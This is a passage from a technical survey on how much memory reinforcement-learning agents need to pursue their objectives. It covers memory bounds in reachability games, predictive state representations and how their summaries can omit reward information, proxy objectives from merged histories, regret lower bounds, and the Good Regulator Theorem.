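The only incomparable pairs of classes are "only *a*" and "only *b*", and "then only *c*" and "then only *d*". No three classes are mutually incomparable, so two states are enough for a memory fitted to the graph.

Two colour-only states are not enough. One state would have to stand for "only *a*" and the other for "only *b*". In either case, a *c* or a *d* doesn't change the class, so neither colour could change the memory state. This would still hold after both *a* and *b* had occurred, because a colour-only memory can't treat the same colour differently later on. The histories *a*, *b*, *c* and *a*, *b*, *d* would then share a state, although they are incomparable. Bouyer and colleagues give a three-state memory that works. It stays in the first state until a *b* occurs, and the other two states then record whether *c* or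 *d* came last.

Acting does not always take much less memory than judging. A judge needs 2^*k* states to track *k* errands that can be done in any order. For an agent that has to complete them all, *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) proves an upper limit of 2^*k* − 1, just one state fewer. An opponent trying to keep at least one errand undone needs at most as many states as there are ways to choose half of the errands (rounding down if *k* is odd). Colcombet and colleagues prove that in some games the opponent needs that many. For ten errands, the limit is 1,023 states for the agent and 252 for the opponent.

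The exact number of memory states needed is still unknown in some special cases, such as when the agent can do each errand in only two places. *Lower Bounds on Adam's Memory in Generalized Reachability Games* (2026) shows that the opponent sometimes needs more than four states in this case. Researchers had thought it plausible that four were always enough. The paper's counterexamples, found with computer help, include a game with five errands where the opponent needs five states and one with six errands where it needs six.

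### Finding the smallest memory

A computer can quickly minimise an automaton by merging equivalent states, but finding the smallest memory for acting is harder. Bouyer and colleagues prove that, for regular objectives of either avoiding or reaching something, it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of colour-only states is enough. A computer can quickly check a proposed memory, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Such a method would also give a quick way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

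Finding the smallest memory is hard because the memory must be updated. For a safety objective, it means sorting the automaton's states into as few groups as possible, where groups may overlap. Any two states in a group must be comparable, and each colour must send all the members of a group into a single group. The second requirement makes the problem at least as hard as finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Without that requirement, the number of groups needed would be the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable states, as it is for graph-fitted memory. Bouyer and colleagues have nevertheless written software that finds the smallest memory using a general-purpose logic solver.

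Some objectives concern what keeps happening forever, such as a steady supply of coffee. These are among the omega-regular objectives, which are those that a finite automaton can recognise on an endless run from what keeps recurring in the automaton. The regular safety and reachability objectives are omega-regular too. The two conditions above are not enough for every omega-regular objective. If *a* and *b* must both keep occurring forever, all finite histories are equivalent, as with the coffee, so a single memory state meets both conditions. But the agent may need a second state to alternate between *a* and *b*.

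In *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives*, Casares and Ohlmann (2025) prove that deciding whether *k* memory states are enough for an omega-regular objective is in NP, for both graph-fitted and colour-only memory. This means that whenever *k* states are enough, there is a proof that a computer can check quickly. The proof is an automaton whose states fall into *k* groups, with a ranking inside each group. Before this result, nobody knew whether any algorithm could compute the graph-fitted requirement, even for reachability objectives alone. They also prove that the requirement is the same for finite and infinite graphs, and note that the colour-only requirement can be exponentially larger than the graph-fitted one.

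Randour describes a related result, that the omega-regular objectives are exactly those for which a finite colour-only memory is enough for both players in all graphs, including infinite ones. The rule against surplus coffees is not omega-regular. The assistant needs only one memory state to follow it, but no finite memory is enough in every graph for an opponent trying to make the assistant break it.

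### What the counts do not cover

These requirements cover all graphs, so an agent in one particular building may need less memory. For regular objectives, Bouyer and colleagues prove that a colour-only memory that suffices in every finite graph without an opponent also suffices in every graph with one, so hostile opponents do not raise the requirement.

The theory also assumes that each play is either won or lost. It doesn't require the agent to act sensibly at a vertex where it cannot force a win, even if a later mistake by the opponent would let the agent win. All wins count the same, even if some come sooner or with fewer resources. An agent that maximises its expected reward in one environment may need more memory than the count suggests, as with the owner who wants exactly three washes. It may also need less. Randour points out that if *a* and *b* must both keep occurring, a memoryless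 agent that chooses between them at random succeeds with probability 1, which is almost as good as a guarantee and takes one state instead of two.

Combining objectives can sharply increase the memory an agent needs. Randour describes a commuter who wants a short average journey and also a high probability of arriving within 40 minutes. The train is late three times out of four, while the bicycle always takes the same time. One of the best compromises is to try the train twice and then cycle, which requires remembering the failed attempts. Casares and Ohlmann (2022) note in *Characterising memory in infinite games* that, in a worst-case setting, keeping one energy level above zero takes no memory. Keeping several levels above zero at once takes finite memory, but no fixed number of states is enough for every graph.

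An agent with few memory states is not necessarily simple, either. Randour observes that a memoryless strategy can be an enormous table with a separate entry for every vertex. To follow the strategies in these proofs, the agent must also know from which classes it can still win at each vertex. This requires a complete map of the graph, which an agent that is still learning its environment does not have.

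### Records kept in the environment

As with reward machines, treating the memory state as part of the agent's position makes the agent memoryless. Colcombet and colleagues use this step several times in their proofs. A record the agent can see in the world, such as the order slip beside the coffee machine, therefore serves the same purpose as one inside the agent. *The act of remembering* (2020) describes a general version of the slip, an external memory that the agent changes through its actions and reads as part of its next observation.

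Some environments keep records without any such design. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page, so a folded page proves that the reader has already seen it unfolded. They prove that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing information about the next observation. The theorem is about prediction, so it does not by itself show that the agent needs less memory to pursue its objective.

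Martin and colleagues also trained agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with and without a visible path. Linear agents that could see the shortest path earned more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than agents that saw no path earned with 64. When no path was visible, linear agents with fewer than 256 weights could not reach the goal.

This is weaker evidence about memory than it may seem, because the number of weights measures how complicated a rule the agent can learn, not how many histories it can tell apart. The shortest path also showed the way to the goal instead of recording where the agent had been. Random paths and geometric landmarks helped in some cases too, perhaps because they made places easier to recognise. In a more relevant test, each agent left a fading trail of its own movements. An agent with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as a larger agent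 without one, though the evidence was weaker for agents with 400 weights.

When an agent relies on the environment for memory, something else can change the record. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes a navigation task in which an agent has to remember a cue. The researchers could not tell from ordinary runs whether an agent stored the cue internally or used the nearest wall as a reminder, so they intervened partway through a run. They found that an agent without internal memory was relying on the wall and generalised poorly. In the office, an assistant that relies on the order slip will miss a coffee if somebody removes the slip.

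## Summaries that predict the future, and the rewards they can miss

The memory counts so far are for a known objective. A designer who doesn't know the objective in advance could instead have the agent remember whatever helps it predict what it will observe. But even a summary that predicts every possible future can leave out information that a reward depends on, such as the order bit in the coffee example.

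### Describing the present by tests

In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed to describe an agent's situation by the likely results of experiments. A test is a sequence of actions with an observation after each, such as "press the button, see a green light, press it again, see a red light". The probability of a test after a history *h* is the chance of getting its observations, in order, if the agent takes its actions:

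P(test | *h*) = P(observations *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ | history *h*, actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)

A predictive state is a list of test probabilities from which the agent can work out the probability of every other test.

In their example, the agent is in one of five positions in a row but cannot see which. The action "float" moves it one position left or right with equal probability, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the end. It always observes 0 after floating. The action "reset" moves it to the far-right position, and it observes 1 if it was already there and 0 otherwise. Just after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. The probability of a 1 falls to 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and 0.3125 after five or six, and it approaches 0.2 as the floats continue. As with the coffee request, no fixed window of recent steps is enough to calculate this probability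 exactly.

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) arranges such probabilities in a table with a row for every history and a column for every test. In this small part of the table for the example, each column gives the probability that a reset will show 1 after some further floats.

| Floats since the last reset | No further floats | 1 further float | 2 further floats | 3 further floats | 4 further floats |
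|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

The full table is infinite in both directions, but every other column is a weighted sum of these five. If *p*₀ to *p*₄ are the entries in a row, for example, the entry for five further floats is

*p*₅ = 0.0625*p*₀ − 0.0625*p*₁ − 0.75*p*₂ + 0.75*p*₃ + *p*₄

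For the first row this gives 0.3125, the correct value. The five tests are core tests, meaning that none of their columns is a weighted sum of the other four and that every remaining column in the table is a weighted sum of these five. A table can have different sets of core tests, but they all have the same size, which is the rank of the table.

An agent that keeps only the core probabilities can also update them. After it takes action *a* and observes *o*, the new probability of a core test *q* is

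P(*q* | *h*, *a*, *o*) = P(*a*, *o*, then *q* | *h*) / P(*a*, *o* | *h*)

Both parts of this fraction are test probabilities after the old history, so each is a weighted sum of the old core probabilities. In the example, a float always gives a 0, so the denominator is 1. Each number then moves one column to the left, and the formula for *p*₅ fills the last column. A reset restores the first row.

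### Rank and hidden states

Littman and colleagues proved that the number of core tests never exceeds the number of hidden states in the smallest model of the world. Suppose that there are *k* hidden states. Each test then has *k* probabilities, one for each state in which the agent might start, and these make up the test's outcome vector *u*. An agent that is unsure of the state can average them using its belief state *b*:

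P(test | *h*) = *b*₁(*h*)*u*₁ + … + *b*ₖ(*h*)*u*ₖ

Every row of the table is therefore a mixture of the same *k* rows, one for each hidden state. At most *k* of its rows can be independent, and a table has as many independent columns as independent rows.

The same reasoning gives a way to find core tests when a model is available. The search starts from the empty test and repeatedly adds an action and observation to the front of a test it has already kept. It keeps the longer test if its outcome vector is not a weighted sum of the vectors already found. The search ends with at most *k* tests, none longer than *k* steps.

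The rank can be much smaller than the number of hidden states. Singh and colleagues also cite a process of rank three that no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce. This is possible because the weights in the updates can be negative, unlike the probabilities in a hidden-state model.

An agent can sometimes keep fewer predictions than the rank. In the float example, *p*₀ and *p*₁ together determine the number of floats since the last reset, so these two predictions are enough if the agent can use a more complicated update. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of *k* bits in which the agent sees only one bit and can rotate the ring or flip that bit. The rank is 2^*k*, but *k* + 1 predictions are enough with a nonlinear update.

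### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, uses nearly the same summary. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* defines causal states as groups of histories with the same probability distribution over futures. This definition resembles the Myhill-Nerode relation, but it compares the probabilities of all continuations instead of whether each one is accepted. *Computational Mechanics* proves that the causal states are the minimal sufficient summary for predicting the future, and that this summary is unique except on histories with probability zero.

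The original theory covers processes that an observer only watches. An extension to agents that act groups two histories together if every sequence of future actions would lead to the same distribution of outcomes after either one. Building on this extension, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) prove in *AI in a vat* that every summary that predicts the outcomes using only the past reduces to these groups once states that behave alike are merged.

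In the table of histories and tests, each causal state corresponds to a distinct row, while the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The float example has infinitely many causal states, because each number of floats since the last reset gives a different row, but five numbers are enough to describe any of them. Two rows are identical whenever their core entries are, so the two theories merge exactly the same histories and their summaries lose the same information about the past.

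Neither summary is guaranteed to preserve a reward unless it predicts that reward. Littman and colleagues say they consider only how to predict a system, not how to control it, so they don't designate any observation as a reward.

### When a reward fits the summary

In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Baisero and Amato (2021) worked out when a predictive state can express a reward that depends on the hidden state and the action. For each action *a*, let *R*ₐ be the list of its rewards in the *k* hidden states. The expected reward for *a* after a history *h* is the average of this list weighted by the agent's belief, *b*(*h*)·*R*ₐ. Let *U* be the table with a row for each hidden state and a column for each core test, whose columns are the core outcome vectors. The predictive state is then *p*(*h*) = *b*(*h*)*U*.

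Suppose the designer gives each core test a weight and estimates the reward of the action as the weighted sum of the core probabilities. If *w* is the list of weights, the estimate is

*p*(*h*)·*w* = *b*(*h*)·(*Uw*)

The estimated reward matches the true expected reward for every belief exactly when *R*ₐ = *Uw*, meaning that each action's list of rewards must be a weighted sum of the core outcome vectors.

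Baisero and Amato present the condition as sufficient and necessary, but it is necessary only if the agent's beliefs vary enough. If two states looked alike and the environment picked between them with equal probability before every step, the agent would always consider them equally likely. The average of their rewards would be the correct expected reward, so merging them would introduce no error.

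The condition always holds when the rank equals the number of hidden states, but it fails for some rewards when the rank is lower. With ten hidden states and a rank of five, the lists of rewards that satisfy it form a five-dimensional subspace of a ten-dimensional space. The compression that makes a predictive state attractive can therefore also prevent it from expressing the reward. Any reward defined on the predictive state, however, can also be written as a reward on the hidden states.

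A more complicated function than a weighted sum might recover some rewards that fail the condition, but Baisero and Amato prove that for some rewards no function works. In a world where the agent always observes the same thing, every test has probability 1 after every history, because the only possible observation is certain to occur. The predictive state is then a single number that never changes. Any function of that number and the action must assign a given action the same reward after every history, even though the true expected reward can depend on the history.

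The coffee machine without lights becomes such a world if the agent also cannot see or hear the coffee come out. If every brew uses up the grounds, pressing "brew" makes coffee after "grind" but not after another "brew". The agent could tell which case it is in by remembering its last action. The predictive state leaves out that action because it does not affect anything the agent will observe.

### The loading corridor

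Baisero and Amato's main example is a corridor of five cells. An agent moves left or right, picks up an item at the left end and drops it at the right end, carrying only one item at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for each pickup and each delivery. It can recognise the two ends, but the three cells between them look the same. The agent can be in any of the five cells, loaded or unloaded, so there are ten hidden states.

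The agent's observations never depend on whether it is carrying anything, so in each cell, every test has the same probability whether the agent is loaded or unloaded. The rank is five, one for each cell. Baisero and Amato found the following core tests, shown with their probabilities in each cell.

| Core test | Cell 1 (loading) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (unloading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
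| Left, see loading end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, see middle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, see unloading end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, see middle; left, see loading end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, see middle; right, see middle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reward does depend on the load. In the formal version, an agent that reaches the loading end empty earns its point on the next move and becomes loaded. The reward at that end is 1 in the unloaded state and 0 in the loaded state, and these rewards are reversed at the unloading end. Because the two states have identical test probabilities, no weighted sum of the core tests can give them different rewards, so the accuracy condition fails.

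A designer can at best choose the weights that bring the estimated rewards as close as possible to the true ones, counting every state equally. This gives both states at each end a reward of 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. In the predictive state, the reward is a set of weights of 0.5 and −0.5 on the five tests, and the error becomes visible only after Baisero and Amato translate these weights back into rewards for hidden states.

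Averaging the reward changes the best policy from shuttling between the ends to going to one end and staying there. The task discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. Without averaging, an agent at an end with a point due can shuttle and earn 1 every four moves, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.95⁴), or about 5.4. If it stays, it earns a single point. Under the averaged reward, shuttling is worth 2.7, while staying earns 0.5 at every step and is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.95), or 10.

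Baisero and Amato ran each policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Under the true reward, the best policy, shuttling, scored 4.5 on average, random play scored 1.2, and the policy derived from the predictive state scored 0.6. Under the averaged reward, the predictive-state policy scored 9.1, random play 4.0, and shuttling 2.6. The planning method worked correctly in both cases, but the averaged reward defined a different task.

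Correcting the reward alone would not fix the behaviour, because the summary also lacks information the agent needs to choose its actions. In the middle of the corridor, the agent should go right if it is loaded and left if it is not. Once it has visited an end, its predictive state identifies its exact cell but not whether it is loaded. An agent that always moves the same way from the middle cell can't shuttle. The current view and one bit recording which end the agent visited last would be enough. The five numbers in the predictive state omit that bit but track the exact cell, which the agent doesn't need to know.

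### How common the problem is

To find out how often rewards fail the condition, Baisero and Amato checked 63 small problems from the research literature. Sixty came from a standard online collection, and they added the corridor, the float example and a problem called heaven/hell. Eight failed, including the corridor, heaven/hell and six of the collection's 60.

The condition failed far less often than it would for rewards chosen at random whenever the rank is low, presumably because people who invent test problems tend to reward things the agent can observe. When it did fail, the errors were large. The biggest in each of the eight problems was 0.5 to 1.33 times the size of the largest reward.

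For six of the eight, the planning method settled on a policy in reasonable time. The table gives average returns by the true reward.

| Problem | Best policy | Policy from predictive state | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven/hell | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Load/unload (the corridor) | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Paint | 3.3 | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| Parr | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Stand-tiger | 49.2 | 0.0 | −122.3 |

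Baisero and Amato call the effect of inaccurate rewards catastrophic, which fits four of these six problems. In Parr the loss was small, and in Line4-2goals even random play did as well as the best policy, so no loss could be measured there. The predictive-state policy was worse than random play only in the corridor. In heaven/hell, the approximate reward gave every policy a score of zero, so the agent had no basis for choosing among them.

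These are all small problems with known hidden states, but much larger systems also learn to predict observations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes earlier findings that the geometry of predictive states appears inside neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Two contexts with the same predictive state give the same probabilities for future text, so a network can predict equally well without distinguishing them.

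Training a second network may not recover a distinction missing from the first. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that if a process has finite rank and a second process differs from it slightly, the smallest linear model of the second maps onto that of the first with an error proportional to the difference. Networks that learned these minimal models from similar data would therefore have roughly the same omissions. Whether real networks learn such models is an open question, because a large network can store more than it needs, and Cifuentes notes that no experiment has yet found them inside one.

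### Adding rewards to the tests

Baisero and Amato's repair is to put expected rewards into the table alongside the test probabilities. They define an intent as a test *q* followed by one more action *z*, with the value

*r*(*q*, *z* | *h*) = P(*q* | *h*) × (expected reward of *z* after *h* and *q*)

If the test is empty, the value is the expected reward of the next action. There is also a dummy action that the agent can never take and that has a reward of 1 in every state. When *z* is the dummy action, the value is P(*q* | *h*), so the table still contains all the ordinary test probabilities.

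The rest of the method is unchanged. The designer picks a core set of intents whose columns generate all the others, and the agent updates their values after each action and observation. The number of core intents still cannot exceed the number of hidden states. This summary can express every reward that depends on the hidden state and action. In all six problems, policies planned from it had the same returns as the best policy, apart from small random differences.

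Suppose the agent is in cell 2 of the corridor, and consider the intent "left, see loading end, then any move". The test part has probability 1 whether or not the agent is loaded. But the final move earns 1 if the agent arrived empty and 0 if it arrived loaded, so the repair gives the two states different entries. Adding the intents raises the rank for the corridor from five to nine. The repaired summary is much larger than the one bit the agent needs to act, because it has to give the expected reward of every course of action, including bad ones.

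The repair requires somebody to specify the reward, because the calculation starts from a list of rewards for every hidden state and action. Baisero and Amato leave open how an agent could find a core set of intents from experience, and even a method that did so would need examples of rewards. The repair can therefore preserve only an objective that somebody can already state or measure. If a manager cannot say what makes a division of work fair, there are no values to enter in the new columns.

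Agents trained directly on rewards can acquire the missing information by another route. Ni and colleagues observe that a summary that only has to predict its own next value can be a constant, which predicts itself perfectly and is useless. They prove that the reward can be recovered if the summary *z* also determines *Q*(*z*, *a*), the return from taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards. If *z*′ is the next summary and γ is the discount factor, then

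expected reward of *a* = *Q*(*z*, *a*) − γ × expected value of max *Q*(*z*′, *a*′) over next actions *a*′

The optimal return is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next step on, so subtracting the discounted return leaves the immediate reward. The agent therefore doesn't need to train a separate reward predictor, but it still needs rewards during training to learn *Q*.

A summary can also predict reward without predicting observations, as in the earlier example of a world with two independent parts. In *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert and Littman (2019) study worlds where the agent sees the full state. They call a summary reward-predictive if it gives the expected reward at every future step for any sequence of actions. On a 3 × 3 grid with a reward for entering the right-hand column, such a summary can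 keep only the agent's column, which reduces nine states to three.

The definition covers only fixed sequences of actions, which matters when the agent will learn something along the way. Suppose tomorrow's visitor to an office is equally likely to want tea or coffee. In one office, the assistant will get a note in the morning with the visitor's choice, and in another it will get no note. Any fixed plan has an even chance of success in both offices, so a summary could meet the definition without distinguishing them. But an assistant that can read the note is certain to succeed. Intents distinguish the two offices because they include the observations that come before the reward.

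### Letting the agent see its rewards

A simpler remedy is to count the reward as part of what the agent observes. An action's expected reward is then the sum of each possible reward multiplied by the probability of observing it. Those probabilities belong to one-step tests, so the predictive state can always express the expected reward. The same change works for causal states. Rosas and colleagues note that an outcome in their framework can combine an observation with a reward signal. Two histories that lead to different rewards then fall into different groups.

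Baisero and Amato object that this changes the problem. In the usual formulation, the reward measures how well the agent did, and the agent cannot see it while acting. An agent that sees its rewards can use them as evidence about the hidden state. Suppose the office assistant didn't catch whether somebody wanted tea or coffee, but sees a reward as soon as it serves the right drink. It can serve one and, if no reward appears, bring the other. If it couldn't see the reward, it would do better to ask first. So the best policy for one version of the task can be a poor one for the other.

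They also point out that rewards are often available during training but not when the agent is in use. Ni and colleagues make the same assumption in their analysis. A policy that depends on the reward signal would lose part of its input once the agent is in use. For example, a person who asks an assistant to divide work fairly may not judge the result until the end of the month, and may never give it a score.

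## What an agent loses when its memory merges histories that matter

In Baisero and Amato's loading corridor, the agent stayed at one end because its summary averaged the rewards of a loaded and an empty agent. Any summary that merges histories with different rewards averages them in this way. An agent can therefore learn everything its summary allows and still pursue a proxy objective. Recent theorems put a lower limit on the resulting loss.

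### The average reward over merged histories

Suppose an office assistant looks into a quiet room once an hour. With probability 0.7, somebody has ordered coffee since the last visit, and an unfilled order lapses before the next visit. Serving earns 1 if an order is open and −1 if not, and waiting earns 0. An assistant that remembers orders serves only when one is open, so it earns 0.7 per visit on average.

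An assistant without this memory has to treat every visit alike. If it serves, it earns on average

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Since waiting earns nothing, the assistant's best policy is to serve every time. For this assistant, the task is the same as one in which orders don't exist and every cup earns 0.4. Always serving is the perfect policy for that task and a proxy for the real one. More training will not recover the missing 0.3 per visit, because the assistant already does as well as it can with its memory.

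As in Gaon and Brafman's version, the proxy depends on how often people ask. If an order is open with probability *p*, a cup earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which changes sign at one half. So assistants in two offices with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 behave in opposite ways, even though the people in both offices want the same thing from them. The loss compared with an assistant that remembers is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it is largest when orders are open half the time.

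Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, give the general form of this average. If *z* is the agent's memory state and *s* is the true situation, the reward that the agent learns for action *a* is

*r*(*z*, *a*) = sum over *s* of P(*s* | *z*) × *r*(*s*, *a*)

When the reward depends on history, *s* must include the relevant facts about the past, such as whether an order is open. The chances of moving from one memory state to the next are averages of the same kind. Sinha and colleagues study a version of Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values for the averaged task if the agent explores with a fixed policy that keeps trying every action in every memory state. In a simulated world with four states and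 two distinct observations, the estimates from 25 runs of 100,000 steps settled on the values that the theorem predicts.

### Averages that shift with the agent's behaviour

The weights P(*s* | *z*) reflect how often the agent is in each situation, and the agent's actions can affect this. In the first example they didn't, because unfilled orders lapsed. Suppose instead that orders stay open until the assistant fills them, and that a request arrives between visits with probability 0.3. As before, a second request has no effect while the first is open.

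Let *p* now be the share of visits on which an assistant without memory serves, choosing at random, and let *x* be the long-run chance that an order is open when it arrives. An order is open if a request has just come in, or if none has but an earlier order went unfilled:

*x* = 0.3 + 0.7 × *x*(1 − *p*), so *x* = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*p*)

| Share of visits on which it serves | Chance that an order is open | Average reward for a cup |
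|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 43% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.32 | −0.35 |

An assistant that rarely serves finds that most of its cups are welcome, so it learns to serve more. Once it serves on most visits, it finds that most cups are unwanted and learns to stop. The proxy swings between "always serve" and "never serve", although neither the office nor the objective has changed. If the assistant adjusts its behaviour gradually, it settles at serving on 43% of visits, where a cup earns nothing on average, so it does no better than if it never served.

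The best share is about 18%, which earns 0.07 per visit. The assistant moves away from this share because a cup still earns about 0.41 there, and it cannot learn that each cup makes the next one less likely to be wanted. Its memory state is the same after serving as after waiting, so both actions appear to lead to the same future. Sinha and colleagues likewise warn that their method may not find the best policy for a given summary, and that the result depends largely on how the agent explores.

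Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, explain that an agent with an insufficient summary can gain by acting at random or by changing its rule over time, neither of which helps when the summary is sufficient. In the office, an assistant that serves on every fifth visit earns 0.13 per visit, because by then an order is open with probability 0.83. This is nearly twice what random serving can earn, but less than half of the 0.3 that an assistant with the order bit earns. A rule that changes over time uses the clock as extra memory, and Sinha and Mahajan prove that an agent that can use such a rule no longer gains from randomness.

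In one example, an agent walks along an endless row of cells, each in one of two colours. The right action in a cell gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one gives a reward of -1 and sends it back to the start. An agent that follows the right fixed sequence of actions never makes a mistake. With rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, it earns a total of 10, while an agent that must always take the same action in cells of the same colour earns about 4 at best.

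### A lower limit on the loss

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets to prove a general lower limit on how much an agent loses by merging histories. Each bet is on a test, which consists of a planned sequence of actions and a possible outcome in the observations that follow. The agent bets for or against the outcome, the actions are carried out whichever way it bet, and it wins if it was right.

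The margin *m* of a bet is the distance between the outcome's probability and one half, so the better side wins with probability ½ + *m*. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction of this best success rate that the agent gives up. An agent that picks the worse side with probability *w* wins with probability ½ + *m* − 2*mw*, so

regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

Suppose two histories end in the same observation, and a test's outcome has probability at least ½ + *g* after the first history and at most ½ − *g* after the second. An agent that merges the histories must bet the same way after both. If it bets on the outcome with probability *q*, it picks the worse side with probability 1 − *q* after the first history and *q* after the second. These probabilities add up to 1 for any *q*, so randomising does not help. Averaged over the two histories, the agent's regret is at least *c*/2, where *c* =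 4*g*/(1 + 2*g*).

For an evaluation that draws pairs of histories and tests at random, this gives

average regret ≥ merged mass × *c*/2

The merged mass is the probability that the agent merges the two histories and the test separates them by the margin *g*. Suppose *g* is 0.25, so the outcome has a probability of at least 0.75 after one history and at most 0.25 after the other. Then *c* is 2/3, and a merged mass of 0.3 means an average regret of at least 0.1. Conversely, an agent with an average regret of 0.02 can have a merged mass of at most 0.06.

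The agent doesn't have to be optimal or deterministic for this to hold. Because the bound concerns averages, an agent can also lose little by merging histories that rarely come up or that few tests separate.

To choose a side in an even bet, an agent only needs to know whether a probability is above or below one half. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 call for the same bet, and Nayebi constructs pairs of worlds in which the probabilities differ but the best bets are the same for every test. If the agent instead chooses between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with known odds, its choices across many different odds reveal the probability itself. More finely graded goals therefore require the agent to make finer distinctions.

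Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to keep distinctions that its goals never test. The bets are about future observations, so they can miss the order bit for the same reason that predictive states can, and an assistant could have zero regret on every bet while forgetting every order.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves a related result about reconstructing an agent's environment from its choices. The reconstruction is less accurate if the agent acts at random, because the agent can mix strategies instead of learning exactly which one is best.

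### When two versions of a task need different actions

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for rewards instead of bets. They consider an agent that is in one of two versions of an environment and isn't told which. Any nearly optimal policy passes through the same state in both versions, but no action there is good in both. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both versions must therefore usually have a different memory state in each when it gets there.

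The closer the agent comes to the best possible return in both versions, the more its memory must differ between them. Suppose that in each version it falls short by a tenth of what it would lose by always choosing wrongly at that point. The two distributions over memory states must then be at least 0.8 apart, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If one action is good enough in both versions, the result doesn't require any difference. For example, an assistant doesn't need to remember who drinks coffee and who drinks tea if everyone would be just as happy with water.

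Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent sees whether its goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm, but in one version of the world the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent can find out which version it is in only by trying a control and seeing which way it moves. A network without memory reached the goal in 19% of final test episodes, compared with 88% for a network that also received the last three steps, including its own actions.

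An agent without memory can succeed half the time by committing to either arm. This one did worse because the same view at the fork required opposite actions in different training episodes, so it often hesitated there until time ran out. Merging histories can therefore disrupt learning as well as limit how well the best policy can do. Recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, succeeded in 75% to 78% of episodes. A recurrent network that was told which version it was in also reached only 78%, so their remaining failures probably came from training rather than missing information.

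The researchers also tried to identify the version of the world from each network's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, their accuracy was no better than chance, since the corridor gives no evidence about the controls. After a network had tried an arm and come back, their accuracy was 97% to 100% if the network had memory and still at chance if it did not. These results come from eight training runs per network in one very simple world.

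### The Good Regulator Theorem

The idea that success requires particular internal information is much older. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." By "regulator" they meant anything that responds to a system to control an outcome. The paper influenced control theory and cognitive science, but it proves less than its title claims.

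As Wentworth (2021) explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Conant and Ashby showed that if a regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible (minimises its entropy) and contains no needless randomness, its response is a fixed function of the system's state. By this standard, a device that merely copies its input counts as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's full state, so the regulator doesn't have to work out what that state is.

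A regulator that sees only partial data and maximises expected utility acts as if it had calculated the probability of each state given the data, because its best response depends only on those probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the same for a regulator with partial data that minimises entropy. It also stresses that such results describe only the regulator's behaviour, not what happens inside it. A commenter on the post objected that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything, and that low entropy does not show whether the temperature is right. The author replied that a narrow range of outcomes is often necessary for achieving a goal, though not sufficient.

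To get a result about what the regulator stores, Wentworth splits its information into two rounds. The regulator first sees some data *X* and keeps a memory *M* of them. It then loses access to *X*, receives a second piece of information *Y*, and chooses its response from *M* and *Y* alone. *Y* can change which decision problem, or "game", the regulator faces. The result requires four conditions:

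- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, so the regulator has to store some of it.
- The regulator stores as little information as it can while remaining optimal.
- Whenever two values of *X* imply different probabilities for the system's state, some possible game calls for different play after them.

Under these conditions, *M* must be equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's states given *X*. If two values of *X* imply the same distribution, the best play is the same in every game, so storing any difference between them would waste memory. If they imply different distributions, the last condition guarantees a game in which the best play differs, and a regulator that had merged them would play that game wrongly for at least one of the two values.

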